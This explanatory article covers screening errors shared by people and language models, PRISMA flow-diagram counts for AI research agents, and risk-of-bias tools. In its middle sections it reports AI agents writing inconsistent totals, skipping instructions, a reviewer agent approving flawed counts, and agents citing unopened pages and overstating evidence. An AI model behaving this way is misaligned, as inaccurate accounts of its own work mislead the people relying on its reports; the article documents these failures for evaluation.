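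If a reviewer keeps an irrelevant record, a colleague spends some time reading it unnecessarily. Discarding a relevant record is worse, because nobody on the team is likely to look at it again. Many teams therefore use dual screening, in which two reviewers independently decide whether each record is eligible. This takes a lot of work. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, cite an average of about 89 seconds per record. At that rate, one person would need about 49 hours to screen 2,000 records, and a second screener would double the total.

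### What a second screener adds

Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, measured the benefit of a second screener in a randomised trial on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where volunteers screen abstracts. After a training exercise, 280 participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts about either a drug treatment or a public health topic. The correct answers came from two published reviews. Sensitivity, the share of relevant studies kept, was 86.6% (95% confidence interval 80.6% to 91.2%) for single screeners and 97.5% (95.1% to 98.8%) for pairs.

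Pairs also kept more irrelevant records. Specificity, the share of irrelevant records that screeners correctly discard, was 79.2% for one person and 68.7% for a pair. A pair would therefore send 313 of every 1,000 irrelevant abstracts on to full-text reading, compared with 208 for one person.

The benefit of a second screener depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes. Suppose a team keeps any record that either screener wants to keep, so it loses a study only when both miss it. Each screener misses a share *q* of the relevant studies, and *r* is the correlation between their mistakes. Then:

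share missed by both = *q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*)

The term added to *q*² is the covariance of the two screeners' mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, *r* is 0 and only *q*² remains. If *r* is 1, the screeners miss exactly the same studies, so the formula reduces to *q* and the second screener catches nothing the first missed.

With *q* = 0.134, as in the trial, a pair would miss 18 of 1,000 relevant studies if their mistakes were independent (*r* = 0), and about 76 if the correlation were 0.5. Those figures correspond to sensitivities of 98.2% and 92.4%. Gartlehner and colleagues observed 97.5%, which under this rule implies an *r* of only about 0.06. Many teams settle disagreements by discussion and may decide to exclude a relevant study, so their sensitivity could be lower than the formula suggests.

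Two readers are more likely to make the same mistake when something about a record misleads them both. Suppose the abstract of a standing-desk trial reports leg discomfort and doesn't mention that the researchers also measured back pain. Two careful readers might both discard the trial. But one may happen to know that such trials usually measure back pain, and keep it.

### Running the same model twice

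An AI system can easily screen every record a second time, but both runs use the same trained model and normally the same prompt, so if one run misclassifies an abstract, the other probably will too. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) examined disagreements between models and human raters in six software engineering reviews. It traced the models' failures to recurring causes, such as ambiguous key terms, details missing from the abstract, and too much weight on keywords. A second run may correct a random error, but the model will probably interpret an ambiguous term the same way again.

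*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) provides data on such shared misses. The review was about how people interpret one another's gaze. The review lead screened 1,131 records, four trained student assistants divided the same records among themselves, and AI models screened them in seven runs. After full-text reading, 316 records proved eligible.

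The lead, the student team and two identical runs of GPT-5.4 each missed about 17% of the eligible records, but the share missed varied far more between pairs. In this table, a pair keeps any record that either member keeps, and the correlations are calculated from the study's counts.

| Pair | Records kept for full-text reading | Eligible records missed by both | Expected if mistakes were independent | Correlation of mistakes |
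|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review lead and student team | 647 | 6 | 10 | −0.08 |
| Review lead and GPT-5.4 | 648 | 9 | 9 | −0.01 |
| Student team and GPT-5.4 | 648 | 20 | 10 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 820 | 21 | 13 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 548 | 40 | 9 | 0.68 |

Running GPT-5.4 a second time raised sensitivity from 83% to 87%, while combining the lead's decisions with the students' raised it to 98%. The two GPT-5.4 runs agreed on 92% of all records, which might have reassured a team that didn't know how many eligible studies both runs had missed.

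The study probably understates the correlations because its counts leave out eligible studies that the lead, the students, Gemini 3 and the first GPT-5.4 run all missed. Figalová and colleagues could confirm that a record was eligible only if at least one of those four had kept it. The lead also judged all the full texts alone after screening the abstracts, which may have favoured the lead's own selections. The study covered only one review, on a topic that required a lot of interpretation.

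### Using different models

GPT-5.4 worked better when paired with a different model than with a second run of itself, although the pair with Gemini 3 left far more to read. Research on other tasks suggests that different models still share many mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge true and false statements, and used a general version of the formula above that allows the two models to have different error rates. With one of their methods, which read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, the correlation between mistakes was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families.

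Yet mixing families only reduced the share of false statements that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. This share also depends on how often each model is wrong, so adding a more independent model doesn't help much if it makes more mistakes. Better models may not solve the problem either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors. Progress could therefore lower *q* while raising *r*.

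Adding more models brings diminishing returns. The number of independent votes that *k* equally correlated judges are worth is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas if their mistakes were independent, this would be expected on less than one item in the whole test. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. It measures error as the difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the correlations for screening.

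Some review teams already use agreement between models to decide which records people should check. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) had DeepSeek and Mistral models screen records separately and sent their disagreements to a person. The paper warns that agreement shows consistency and doesn't independently measure accuracy. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) accepts a decision only if three models agree and leaves the rest to people. The models agreed on about four in five abstracts, and sensitivity among those ranged from 85% to 100% across six datasets.

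This saves a lot of reading, but if all three models discard a relevant study, no person sees it. Hilkenmeier and colleagues try to limit this risk by having people screen 10% to 20% of the records first. If the models do badly on this sample, the team goes back to manual screening. Pairing each model with a person would save less time, but in the gaze review the lead and GPT-5.4 together missed only nine eligible records.

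### How accurately models screen

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Christian Cao and colleagues, reports some of the best results for AI screening. Their system, otto-SR, screened 32,357 records from five reviews with a sensitivity of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level human researchers. Specificity was about 98% for both. In a 2026 conference abstract with the same title, Cao describes the human method as a dual workflow and calls the system's performance "superhuman".

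The test used the original reviewers' final decisions as the right answers, so any disagreement by the human researchers about a borderline study counted as a mistake, even if their judgement was reasonable. The 81.7% may therefore partly measure disagreement between two competent teams.

Cao and colleagues also used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, and two people checked every discrepancy. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches. Including them made pooled results statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in another. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the developers had not released the system as of 2026, which makes it hard for outsiders to test.

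Sensitivity varies widely in other evaluations. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* reports sensitivity of up to 100% for models, compared with 77.5% for the best human. The test used 800 abstracts, balanced between relevant and irrelevant, that the researchers had also used to choose their prompts, so it was easier than a real search. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three models on five reviews and found sensitivity of 77% to 100% at the abstract stage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a 2026 review that used models to help with screening, one version of Llama reached 67.5% and a newer one 80%. The reviewers judged both too low for a model to exclude studies alone.

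The screening procedure can matter as much as the choice of model. When Figalová and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 all 1,131 records in one file, it kept 67% of the eligible records. It kept 83% when they supplied them in batches of about 100.

Newer models don't always do much better. Huotala and colleagues compared eight newer models with seven older ones on software engineering reviews. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when a model's decisions match the human reviewers' exactly and about 0 when it is guessing. The average rose only from 0.347 to 0.365. One possible reason is that the human decisions contain mistakes, which would lower the score of even a perfect screener. Scores also varied more between reviews than between models, so a model's success on one topic is weak evidence of how it will do on the next.

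Some evaluations use measures that hide missed studies. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) describes a test in which a small model, Gemma 7B, discarded all 4,496 records it classified, including the 172 relevant ones. Its decisions were still 96% correct, because nearly all the records were irrelevant. Madeyski and colleagues examined 29 evaluations, of which only seven reported full counts of each kind of correct and incorrect decision. Five claimed that models saved work, but none of these assigned a penalty to the studies the models missed.

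A planned experiment could compare AI tools with conventional methods more directly. It would randomly allocate AI tools to 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, according to slides on the National Academies website.

### Naming the excluded studies

Whether people or models do the screening, readers can't check individual exclusions unless the review team names the studies. PRISMA item 16b requires teams to name excluded studies that might appear eligible. Page and colleagues say these include studies that meet most of the criteria, such as a trial with the right patients and treatment but the wrong control group. They also suggest listing potentially relevant papers that the team could not obtain, and ask teams to state contentious exclusions clearly. In one of their examples, the team names seven excluded studies and says which ineligible treatment several of them tested.

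AMSTAR 2 treats item 7, on excluded studies, as critical, so a review that doesn't list those studies and justify excluding them can't be rated above "low".

Li, Asemota and colleagues (2022), in *AMSTAR 2 appraisal of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, examined 81 reviews of heart failure treatments published in leading journals between 2009 and 2019. Only 5% listed the studies they excluded and justified the exclusions. Li and colleagues question whether AMSTAR 2 should give this item so much weight, because guidelines at the time disagreed about whether authors had to publish a complete list. AMSTAR 2 appeared only in 2017, and PRISMA added item 16b after all these reviews were published, so the 5% figure is weak evidence of how many authors follow the current rule.

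Even authors who want to comply may lack the necessary records. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, followed PRISMA 2020 in a survey of methods for making AI agents safe. One reviewer screened 71 records, read 47 papers in full and excluded nine of those. The survey gives the reasons by category (three, for example, were conference abstracts without accessible content). But the team can't name the nine papers because, as it acknowledges, it didn't keep the individual screening records.

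About four months later, three of the authors, including the original reviewer, screened 37 records from a repeat search. All three accepted 11 papers that were not in the survey, ten of which were available when the original search was run. They also rejected three papers that the survey had included, so the original reviewer reversed three decisions. Dantas and colleagues attribute the ten missing papers to gaps in the original search. Without the screening records, a reader can't check whether the search missed them or the reviewer saw and rejected them.

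Naming the excluded trials lets readers check the exclusions in ways that a count does not. Suppose the standing-desk review excluded three trials because they were too short. If it names them as trials E, F and G, a reader can look them up, find that all three went against standing desks, and see that adding them back reverses the result. The reader can also check whether the reviewers applied the same minimum length to the trials they kept. A specialist who knows of another trial can see whether the team rejected it at this stage.

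If that trial isn't on the list, though, the team may have rejected it based on its abstract. Item 16b doesn't require authors to name every record they reject at that stage, and there may be thousands. So a list of full-text exclusions wouldn't have revealed the 40 eligible studies that both GPT-5.4 runs missed in the gaze review. Figalová and colleagues published the screening decisions for all 1,131 records in a data file, so readers can trace these misses.

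A research agent's saved search results could serve as such a file if the software also recorded which pages the agent didn't open and any reason it gave at the time. The answer could then list only the near misses, and an auditor could use the full file to check a sample of the rest.

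## How would an AI answer count the sources it found and dropped?

A file of every screening decision helps an auditor trace a missing study, but most readers won't open a file with thousands of rows. Reviewers who follow PRISMA summarise their decisions in a flow diagram. It shows how many search results they started with, how many they dropped at each step and how many studies were left. These counts must add up, so readers can check them without repeating the review.

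### The boxes of the flow diagram

The diagram counts reports as well as records and studies. A report is a document about a study, such as a journal article, a conference abstract or a registry entry, and one study can have several reports. In the glossary by Page and colleagues, two records are duplicates only if they refer to the same report. If researchers send similar abstracts about one trial to two conferences, the two records count separately.

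The official template, *PRISMA 2020 flow diagram for new systematic reviews*, starts with the number of records identified, ideally listed separately for each database. The review team subtracts the records it removed before screening, such as duplicates, and screens the rest. It then tries to obtain the full report for each record it kept. The next boxes show how many reports it could not obtain, how many it assessed, and how many it excluded for each reason. The last box gives the number of included studies and the number of reports about them.

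The table fills in these boxes for an invented review of standing desks that includes only trials lasting at least four weeks. The last column comes from the first of two runs of PARIS, the system of AI agents that Cruz and colleagues built for literature reviews.

| Box | Unit | Standing-desk review | PARIS, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified | Records | 2,600 | 488 |
| Removed before screening | Records | 600 | 100 |
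| Screened | Records | 2,000 | 388 |
| Excluded at screening | Records | 1,960 | 238 |
| Sought in full | Reports | 40 | Not given |
| Not retrieved | Reports | 2 | Not given |
| Assessed for eligibility | Reports | 38 | 150 |
| Excluded, with reasons | Reports | 32 | 50 |
| Included | Reports | 6 | Not given |
| Included | Studies | 4 | 100 |

Four sums must hold:

- records identified − records removed = records screened
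- records screened − records excluded = reports sought
- reports sought − reports not retrieved = reports assessed
- reports assessed − reports excluded = reports included

There can be fewer studies than reports, but not normally more. In the standing-desk review, trials A and B each have two reports, so six reports describe four studies. The diagram would show the three one-week trials only as "too short (n = 3)", which is why PRISMA also requires authors to name excluded studies that might appear to qualify.

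When a review reports its counts, readers can quickly spot a missing one. *Quantitative somatosensory assessments in patients with persistent pain following groin hernia repair* reports that 1,094 records were screened and 1,046 excluded. That leaves 48, but only 47 reports were assessed. Perhaps the reviewers could not obtain one of them, though the paper's description of the search doesn't mention it.

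Authors also mix up the units they count. *A comprehensive guide to conduct a systematic review and meta-analysis* explains the diagram with an example whose numbers add up, but the example ends with 50 included "records", when the last box should count studies and reports.

A team that used automation should use the template to report separately the number of records excluded by people and by software. The template also has a line for records that software marked as ineligible before screening began. Without this split, readers couldn't tell whether anyone on the team had looked at the discarded records.

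### A run whose totals add up

The first PARIS run reviewed research on how AI chatbots affect university students' learning. It found 478 records in databases and ten by following citations. An agent called the curator screened the 388 left after duplicates were removed. It rejected 238, accepted 78 and marked 72 as borderline.

In PARIS, the researcher was supposed to decide the borderline cases but told the conductor, the agent that directs the others, to do it instead. The conductor wrote its own inclusion rule and excluded 47 of the 72. It later removed three papers it had already included. AI agents therefore made all 288 exclusions, and a diagram that followed the template's footnote would have to attribute them all to software.

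The totals the run reported are all consistent, but one label is misleading. In a PRISMA diagram, "assessed for eligibility" refers to reports the team retrieved for detailed evaluation. The 150 in this run are the papers that the curator accepted or marked as borderline. PARIS had open-access full text for only 56 of the 100 studies it included, so at least 44 of the 150 can't have been read in full. The diagram left out the number of reports sought for retrieval and the number not retrieved, which would have shown this.

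### Four totals from one run

The second run, on AI methods for systematic reviews, produced four different totals for the included papers. The total was 114 in the curator's summary, 117 in its table of topics and 125 in its log of decisions. The dataset that later agents used had 123, because another agent left out two accepted papers when compiling it.

PARIS has a reviewer agent whose checklist includes comparing the PRISMA counts with the decision log. The agent missed all of these differences and recommended accepting the manuscript with minor revisions. Cruz and colleagues found them by comparing the files saved during the run.

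Other records were lost before they were counted. The search agent discarded off-topic results without logging them. For most queries to OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, it captured only the first five or six results because the web tool it used cut off long pages. The final dataset lists 131 papers screened, eight excluded and 123 included. These numbers add up, but they cover only the records that were logged. They also make the search look unusually precise, with 94% of screened papers included, compared with 26% in the first run.

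Cruz and colleagues trace the conflicting totals to agents writing numbers into their reports instead of recalculating them. More generally, many of the system's rules existed only as instructions to a model, and agents sometimes skipped them or improvised. The checks between steps confirmed that a file existed but not that the agent had followed its instructions.

Recalculating totals from the decision log seems to help. The conductor did this at every step of the first run, and the totals stayed the same across the screening files. But the two runs also used different models (Claude Opus 5.5 in the first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the second) and covered different topics, so recounting may not explain the whole improvement. The model that conducted the first run also wrote the published description of it. The team now wants ordinary code to calculate the totals and check them against one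 another.

Code would not fix every disagreement. In the first run, one agent counted 13 studies of chatbots from before large language models and two others each counted 19, because they defined the category differently. Cruz and colleagues propose storing such category labels in the dataset, so that every agent counts the same thing.

The team also rated how well PARIS supports the 27 PRISMA items: eight fully, 11 partially and eight not at all. The fully supported items mostly involve describing the question, the search and the selection of studies. The unsupported items include risk of bias, effect measures and the certainty of the evidence. These ratings come from the agents' written instructions, so they describe what PARIS should do. Study selection counts as fully supported because the instructions call for a reason for every exclusion, even though the second run discarded records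 without logging reasons.

### What "identified" means when nobody reads most of the results

In the chatbot run's first round of searching, the agent counted 240 records as identified, although OpenAlex alone had reported between 18,336 and 94,521 matches for each query. The agent took only the first page of results, ranked by relevance, because the run's settings mentioned "about 200 papers". All the OpenAlex queries together supplied 140 records, less than 1% of the matches for even the narrowest query.

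Neither number describes the search well by itself. Most of the 94,521 matches were probably irrelevant, since OpenAlex matched words anywhere in a paper's text. Reporting them as "identified" would suggest the agent had considered them all. But a reader who sees only "240 records identified" may think the databases held nothing else. A clear report would give the number of matches, how the database ranked them, and how many the agent took, just as a human team should say if it stopped after the first 20 Google results.

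Developers often cap the number of results in an AI search to save time and money, and a round total can be a sign that the search reached the cap. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes up to 1,000 results from each of three sources. Its review of language models in biomedicine began with exactly 3,000 records, which means that every source reached the cap. That total reflects the software's settings and gives readers very little information about the size of the literature.

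### ReviewPilot's counts

Xue and colleagues argue that the deep research tools in ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity don't show which papers they screened or why they excluded them, so they built ReviewPilot. It gives each record one of five labels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include", and a one-sentence reason. It discards only records labelled as definite or probable exclusions, and keeps a record if the model fails to respond. ReviewPilot also asks the model to quote the title or abstract to support its decision, and flags an exclusion for human review if it can't find the quotation there.

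In the biomedical review, 1,705 records remained after screening. ReviewPilot could not retrieve 336 reports and failed to extract data from seven more, which left 1,362. It then excluded 21, leaving 1,341. A second review, on how people interact with language models, began with 2,241 records. ReviewPilot failed to retrieve 153 reports, assessed 827 and excluded 75 of those, leaving 752.

These totals add up, and they include the failed retrievals that the PARIS diagram left out. In the biomedical review, about one in five reports that passed screening were never read in full, which a reader would want to know.

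The last step is less convincing. Xue and colleagues call the final 1,341 and 752 "studies", but each figure is the number of reports assessed minus the number excluded. That subtraction gives the number of studies only if no two reports describe the same study, which seems unlikely among more than a thousand papers. The first PARIS run has the same problem, since its 100 studies are 150 − 50. Recognising that two documents describe the same trial takes more judgement than counting documents, which software can do easily.

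Correct arithmetic also does not show whether the exclusions were right. Two people separately screened a small sample for each topic without seeing ReviewPilot's decisions. Where the two agreed, ReviewPilot's decisions differed from theirs on one of 81 biomedical records and six of 78 in the other review. The samples came from the top 30 results in each source, so they may not represent the harder cases further down. Researchers who inspected the full runs reinstated three excluded records in one review and four in the other, which was possible because ReviewPilot had kept the excluded records and the reasons for excluding them.

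ReviewPilot is not the only system to produce these diagrams. Elicit, a commercial research assistant, also offers them, according to Xue and colleagues.

### The same boxes for an ordinary AI answer

Most people who ask an AI assistant a question don't want a systematic review, but the assistant still finds and discards sources. Each box has a rough equivalent:

| PRISMA box | Equivalent in an AI answer | Complication |
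|---|---|---|
| Records identified | Results returned by the searches | The search engine may report many more matches |
| Duplicates removed | Repeated results | One article can have several web addresses |
| Records screened | Results the model saw as a title and snippet | Software may shorten the list first |
| Reports not retrieved | Pages that failed to open | A paywalled page may open but show only an abstract |
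| Reports assessed | Pages opened | The model may receive only part of a long page |
| Reports included | Pages used in the answer | A log can't show which pages influenced the wording |
| Studies included | Separate studies behind those pages | A press release and an article may describe one trial |

The template's split between people and software is of little use here, because software makes every decision. A more informative count would separate sources the search engine never returned, sources the surrounding program cut off and sources the model rejected. A developer could fix the cutoffs by raising a limit, while the rejections depend on the model's judgement.

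In a systematic review, the included reports are a subset of those the team assessed, but an agent can cite a page it never opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined 65 reports from each of two models with web search. GPT Luna 5.6 had opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). About two-thirds of each model's reports cited sources without opening any of them. For the rest of its information, GPT Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph.

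An answer should therefore count pages it cited after opening them separately from pages it cited from a snippet. The difference can affect the conclusions because a snippet may leave out limitations that appear later in the paper. Singha Roy and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether the reports' claims were stronger than the cited evidence justified, and it found a serious overstatement in 29% of GPT Luna's claims. The share fell to 23% when the researchers gave GPT Luna the full text of the same sources, and to 12% when they also told it to match its claims to the evidence. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 61%, 51% and 25%.

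### Sources that agents find and don't mention

Several studies have found a gap between what agents retrieve and what they cite. In *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) asked tools from OpenAI and Google to survey language technology research in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya. They report that Google's tool often didn't mention many of the sources it had found. This was a small test of early 2025 tools, and the researchers scored the reports themselves.

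*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) counts the relevant pages an answer left out by subtracting the number it cites from the number in the search log. The result can be too low because some companies seem to remove pages from the logs they share, and OpenAI appeared to remove the most. The calculation also has to exclude citations to real pages missing from the log.

Subtracting the number of publications cited from the number of relevant ones found sometimes gives a negative number. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examines a tool that retrieves a median of about 249 passages per report, close to its maximum of 256. The number of relevant publications the tool found was unrelated to the number it cited. For half of the questions, the report cited more publications than the search stage had marked as relevant, so the tool must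 have added some while writing. An accurate count would need a separate entry for sources added after the search stage.

A large gap between the sources found and the sources cited isn't necessarily a fault, since most search results deserve to be dropped. Citing a larger share of them doesn't make an answer better. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from users' questions and divided the number of documents cited by the number retrieved. With the vaguest questions, this share rose by almost three percentage points for the research agent DR Tulu, but its answers met the users' original needs less well, so scoring it on this share would have favored the worse answers.

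The number of searches, as in "Searched the web 20 times", is also a poor guide to how much an agent read. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compares seven models across 1,008 runs and counts searches, retrieved pages, opened pages and valid citations separately. The models ran similar numbers of searches but differed substantially in the other counts. The study also shows that collecting these counts is practical when researchers control the software around the model.

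### A filled-in example

Suppose someone considering buying a standing desk asks an assistant whether it will help their back. The assistant decides to use only trials lasting at least four weeks, then runs three searches that return ten results each. The numbers here are invented.

| Step | Pages | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Returned by the searches | 30 | 30 |
| Repeated results | 6 | 24 |
| Seen as a snippet and never opened | 15 | 9 |
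| Failed to open | 1 | 8 |
| Opened but left out because the trial lasted one week | 3 | 5 |
| Cited after opening | 5 | |
| Cited from a snippet only (one of the 15 above) | 1 | |

The answer has six citations, but they describe only four trials. A journal article and a university press release both describe trial A, and the page that the assistant saw only as a snippet is a news story about trial B. Someone who counted links would overestimate the number of trials by half.

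Few people would study this table before buying a desk. The assistant could put the same information in a short note:

> This answer is based on three searches, which returned 24 different pages. The assistant opened eight of them, and a ninth failed to load. It cites six pages about four trials, including one page it saw only as a search snippet. It left out three trials because they lasted only one week. In those trials, workers with standing desks had slightly more pain. Counting them would change the average from 0.5 points less pain to 0.1 points more.

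The 74-word note takes only about 20 seconds to read, but it makes a 150-word answer about 50% longer. People who see a similar note under every answer will soon stop reading the notes.

The second half of the note is more useful than the first. The first 37 words describe the search, and few buyers would choose differently if the assistant had found 30 pages instead of 24. These numbers might even mislead them, since "24 different pages" sounds like a lot of reading when the assistant opened only eight. The other 37 words could change the decision, because they show that the conclusion depends on leaving out three trials.

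A short answer should mention an exclusion if including the source would change the conclusion, and link to the counts for anyone who wants to check them. It should also say if the assistant opened none of the pages it cites, or read only the first few of many thousands of results. If someone only wants to know what time a shop closes, a link to the shop's own page is enough. A committee writing advice on office furniture for a large employer would need the full table and the names of the excluded trials.

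Producing the table should take little work, because the software already handles every search and every page it opens. The short note is harder, because the assistant has to work out which exclusions matter. In this example, it would need to extract the results of trials E, F and G and recalculate the average with them included. If it had rejected them based on their snippets alone, it might not have those figures and would have to open the pages first.

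## How are the included studies judged?

The standing-desk review included four trials, A to D. Each counts equally in the flow diagram, but flaws in one of them may have made its result misleading. Reviewers therefore judge each study's risk of bias before drawing a conclusion.

*RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) defines bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large randomised trial without any flaws would find. Bias differs from imprecision, which comes from chance and is greater in small trials. Recruiting more people reduces imprecision but does not correct bias, so a biased trial that recruits more people gives a more precise estimate that is still wrong.

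Bias is also different from poor reporting. A paper can fully describe how a quarter of the standing-desk users dropped out, and their absence will still distort the result. Sterne and colleagues avoid the word "quality" because it can cover things that don't bias a result, such as whether the researchers calculated how many participants they needed.

### From signalling questions to a verdict

Cochrane recommends a tool called RoB 2 for the randomised trials in its reviews. It covers five domains, each with a few "signalling questions" about what happened in the trial. Assessors answer yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information, and a flowchart turns the answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. "Probably yes" has the same effect as "yes". Assessors can override the flowchart if they explain why.

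Reviewers judge the risk of bias for each result rather than for the whole trial. A trial of standing desks could be at low risk of bias for sick days, which come from payroll records, and at high risk for back pain, which workers rate themselves.

Suppose trial A gave 50 workers standing desks and 50 workers ordinary ones. After 26 weeks, 38 of the standing-desk users rated their pain at 3.2 on average, and 48 of the others rated theirs at 4.0, a difference of −0.8.

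| Domain | What happened in trial A | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | A computer assigned the desks, and recruiters couldn't predict the next assignment | Low risk |
| Deviations from the intended interventions | Workers knew which desk they had, but nobody changed desks because of the trial | Low risk |
| Missing outcome data | Twelve standing-desk users and two other workers gave no final pain score | High risk |
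| Measurement of the outcome | Workers rated their own pain, knowing which desk they had | Some concerns |
| Selection of the reported result | The analysis followed a plan that the researchers wrote before seeing the results | Low risk |

The third judgement comes from four questions. Did the trial have data for nearly everyone? It did not, because 14 of 100 scores were missing. Is there evidence that the gaps did not bias the result? There is none. Could workers' pain have affected whether they gave a score? It could, since people who found standing painful may have given up. Is this likely to have happened? The answer is "probably yes", because far more people left the standing-desk group. The flowchart then gives "high risk". If the last answer had been "probably no", the judgement would have been "some concerns".

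A short calculation shows why this matters. If the 12 missing standing-desk users would have rated their pain at 6.0 on average, the average for their whole group would be:

(38 × 3.2 + 12 × 6.0) / 50 ≈ 3.9

If the two workers missing from the other group had scored like the rest of that group, the difference would shrink from −0.8 to about −0.1. The missing scores are unknown, so the assessor can only judge the risk that their absence biased the result.

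The overall verdict usually matches that of the worst domain, so trial A's result for pain is at high risk of bias. Concerns in several domains can also add up to "high risk". Funding is not a domain, because Sterne and colleagues expect it to bias results only through the five domains. If a desk manufacturer pays for a trial, assessors can still check how the researchers randomised workers and measured pain.

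### Non-randomised studies and the whole body of evidence

Suppose a company compares employees who asked for standing desks with employees who didn't. Those who asked may have less pain because they were already more active, a problem called confounding. ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomised Studies of Interventions) is a tool for judging such studies. Assessors imagine the randomised trial that would have answered the question and judge how the study falls short of it in seven domains, including confounding and the selection of participants. They rate the risk of bias from "low" to "critical".

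Reviewers then decide how much to trust the evidence as a whole. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high". Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, signs of unpublished studies, or evidence that only indirectly addresses the question. Evidence from non-randomised studies usually starts at "low" but can move up, for example if the effect is very large.

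Reviewers might lower the rating for standing desks twice, to "low", because workers in all four trials rated their own pain and because 400 workers give an imprecise estimate. GRADE counts imprecision separately from bias, so reviewers who also treated a small sample as a source of bias would penalise small trials twice.

### How well people agree

Studies of agreement between assessors usually report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for matches that would happen by chance:

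κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of ratings that match, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

People don't agree very well on RoB 2 ratings. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) cites a study by Minozzi and colleagues in which experienced reviewers had a kappa of only 0.16 for overall verdicts. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026), a three-person panel rated 50 trials from published reviews. The panel's overall verdict matched the review authors' for 54% of trials (κ = 0.36). Panel members agreed with one another more often, at 70% (κ = 0.56).

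Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly every study deserves the same rating. Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, report that two reviewers gave identical ratings 81% of the time, but their kappa was 0.14 because most ratings were "low".

Training seems to help novices agree with experienced assessors, but the evidence is limited. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* (2017) randomly assigned four novices to minimal or intensive training on the older version of Cochrane's tool. Their agreement with experienced assessors, measured by kappa, ranged across domains from 0.10 to 0.81 after minimal training and from 0.41 to 0.90 after intensive training. With so few people, differences in ability could explain the gap.

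In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.57 for agreement among three reviewers using RoB 2 after a week of training. The study had no untrained group for comparison.

A trained team can also be consistent and still disagree with other teams. Huang and Lai's reviewers judged only what each paper's main text reported, while some Cochrane authors had assumed that an experienced trial network concealed the assignments properly, even though the paper didn't mention concealment. Sterne and colleagues allow such assumptions, so the stricter team was not necessarily right.

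### How well AI models agree with people

Recent tests of AI models give very different results. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, gave four models 100 trials from meta-analyses in leading medical journals. The models' agreement with the published overall verdicts, measured by kappa, was between 0.06 and 0.13. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, tested GPT-5 on 97 trials from one Cochrane review and found a kappa of 0.78. GPT-5 gave exactly the same overall verdict as the reviewers 91% of the time.

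GPT-5 is newer than the models Nyrhi and colleagues tested, which probably explains only part of the gap. The much older GPT-3.5 matched 74% of the overall verdicts in Liang's test, so this review may have been unusually easy to reproduce. It also came out in 2023, so its ratings may have been in GPT-5's training data.

Models are often stricter than people. In Gandhi's study, ChatGPT-o3 rated 17 of the 50 trials as high risk, compared with 11 for the panel and six in the original reviews. It still missed more than half of the trials that the panel considered high risk. The prompt may explain some of the strictness, because it told the model to rely only on reported information and not to extrapolate, whereas RoB 2 lets assessors answer "probably yes" when a competent team has left out a routine detail.

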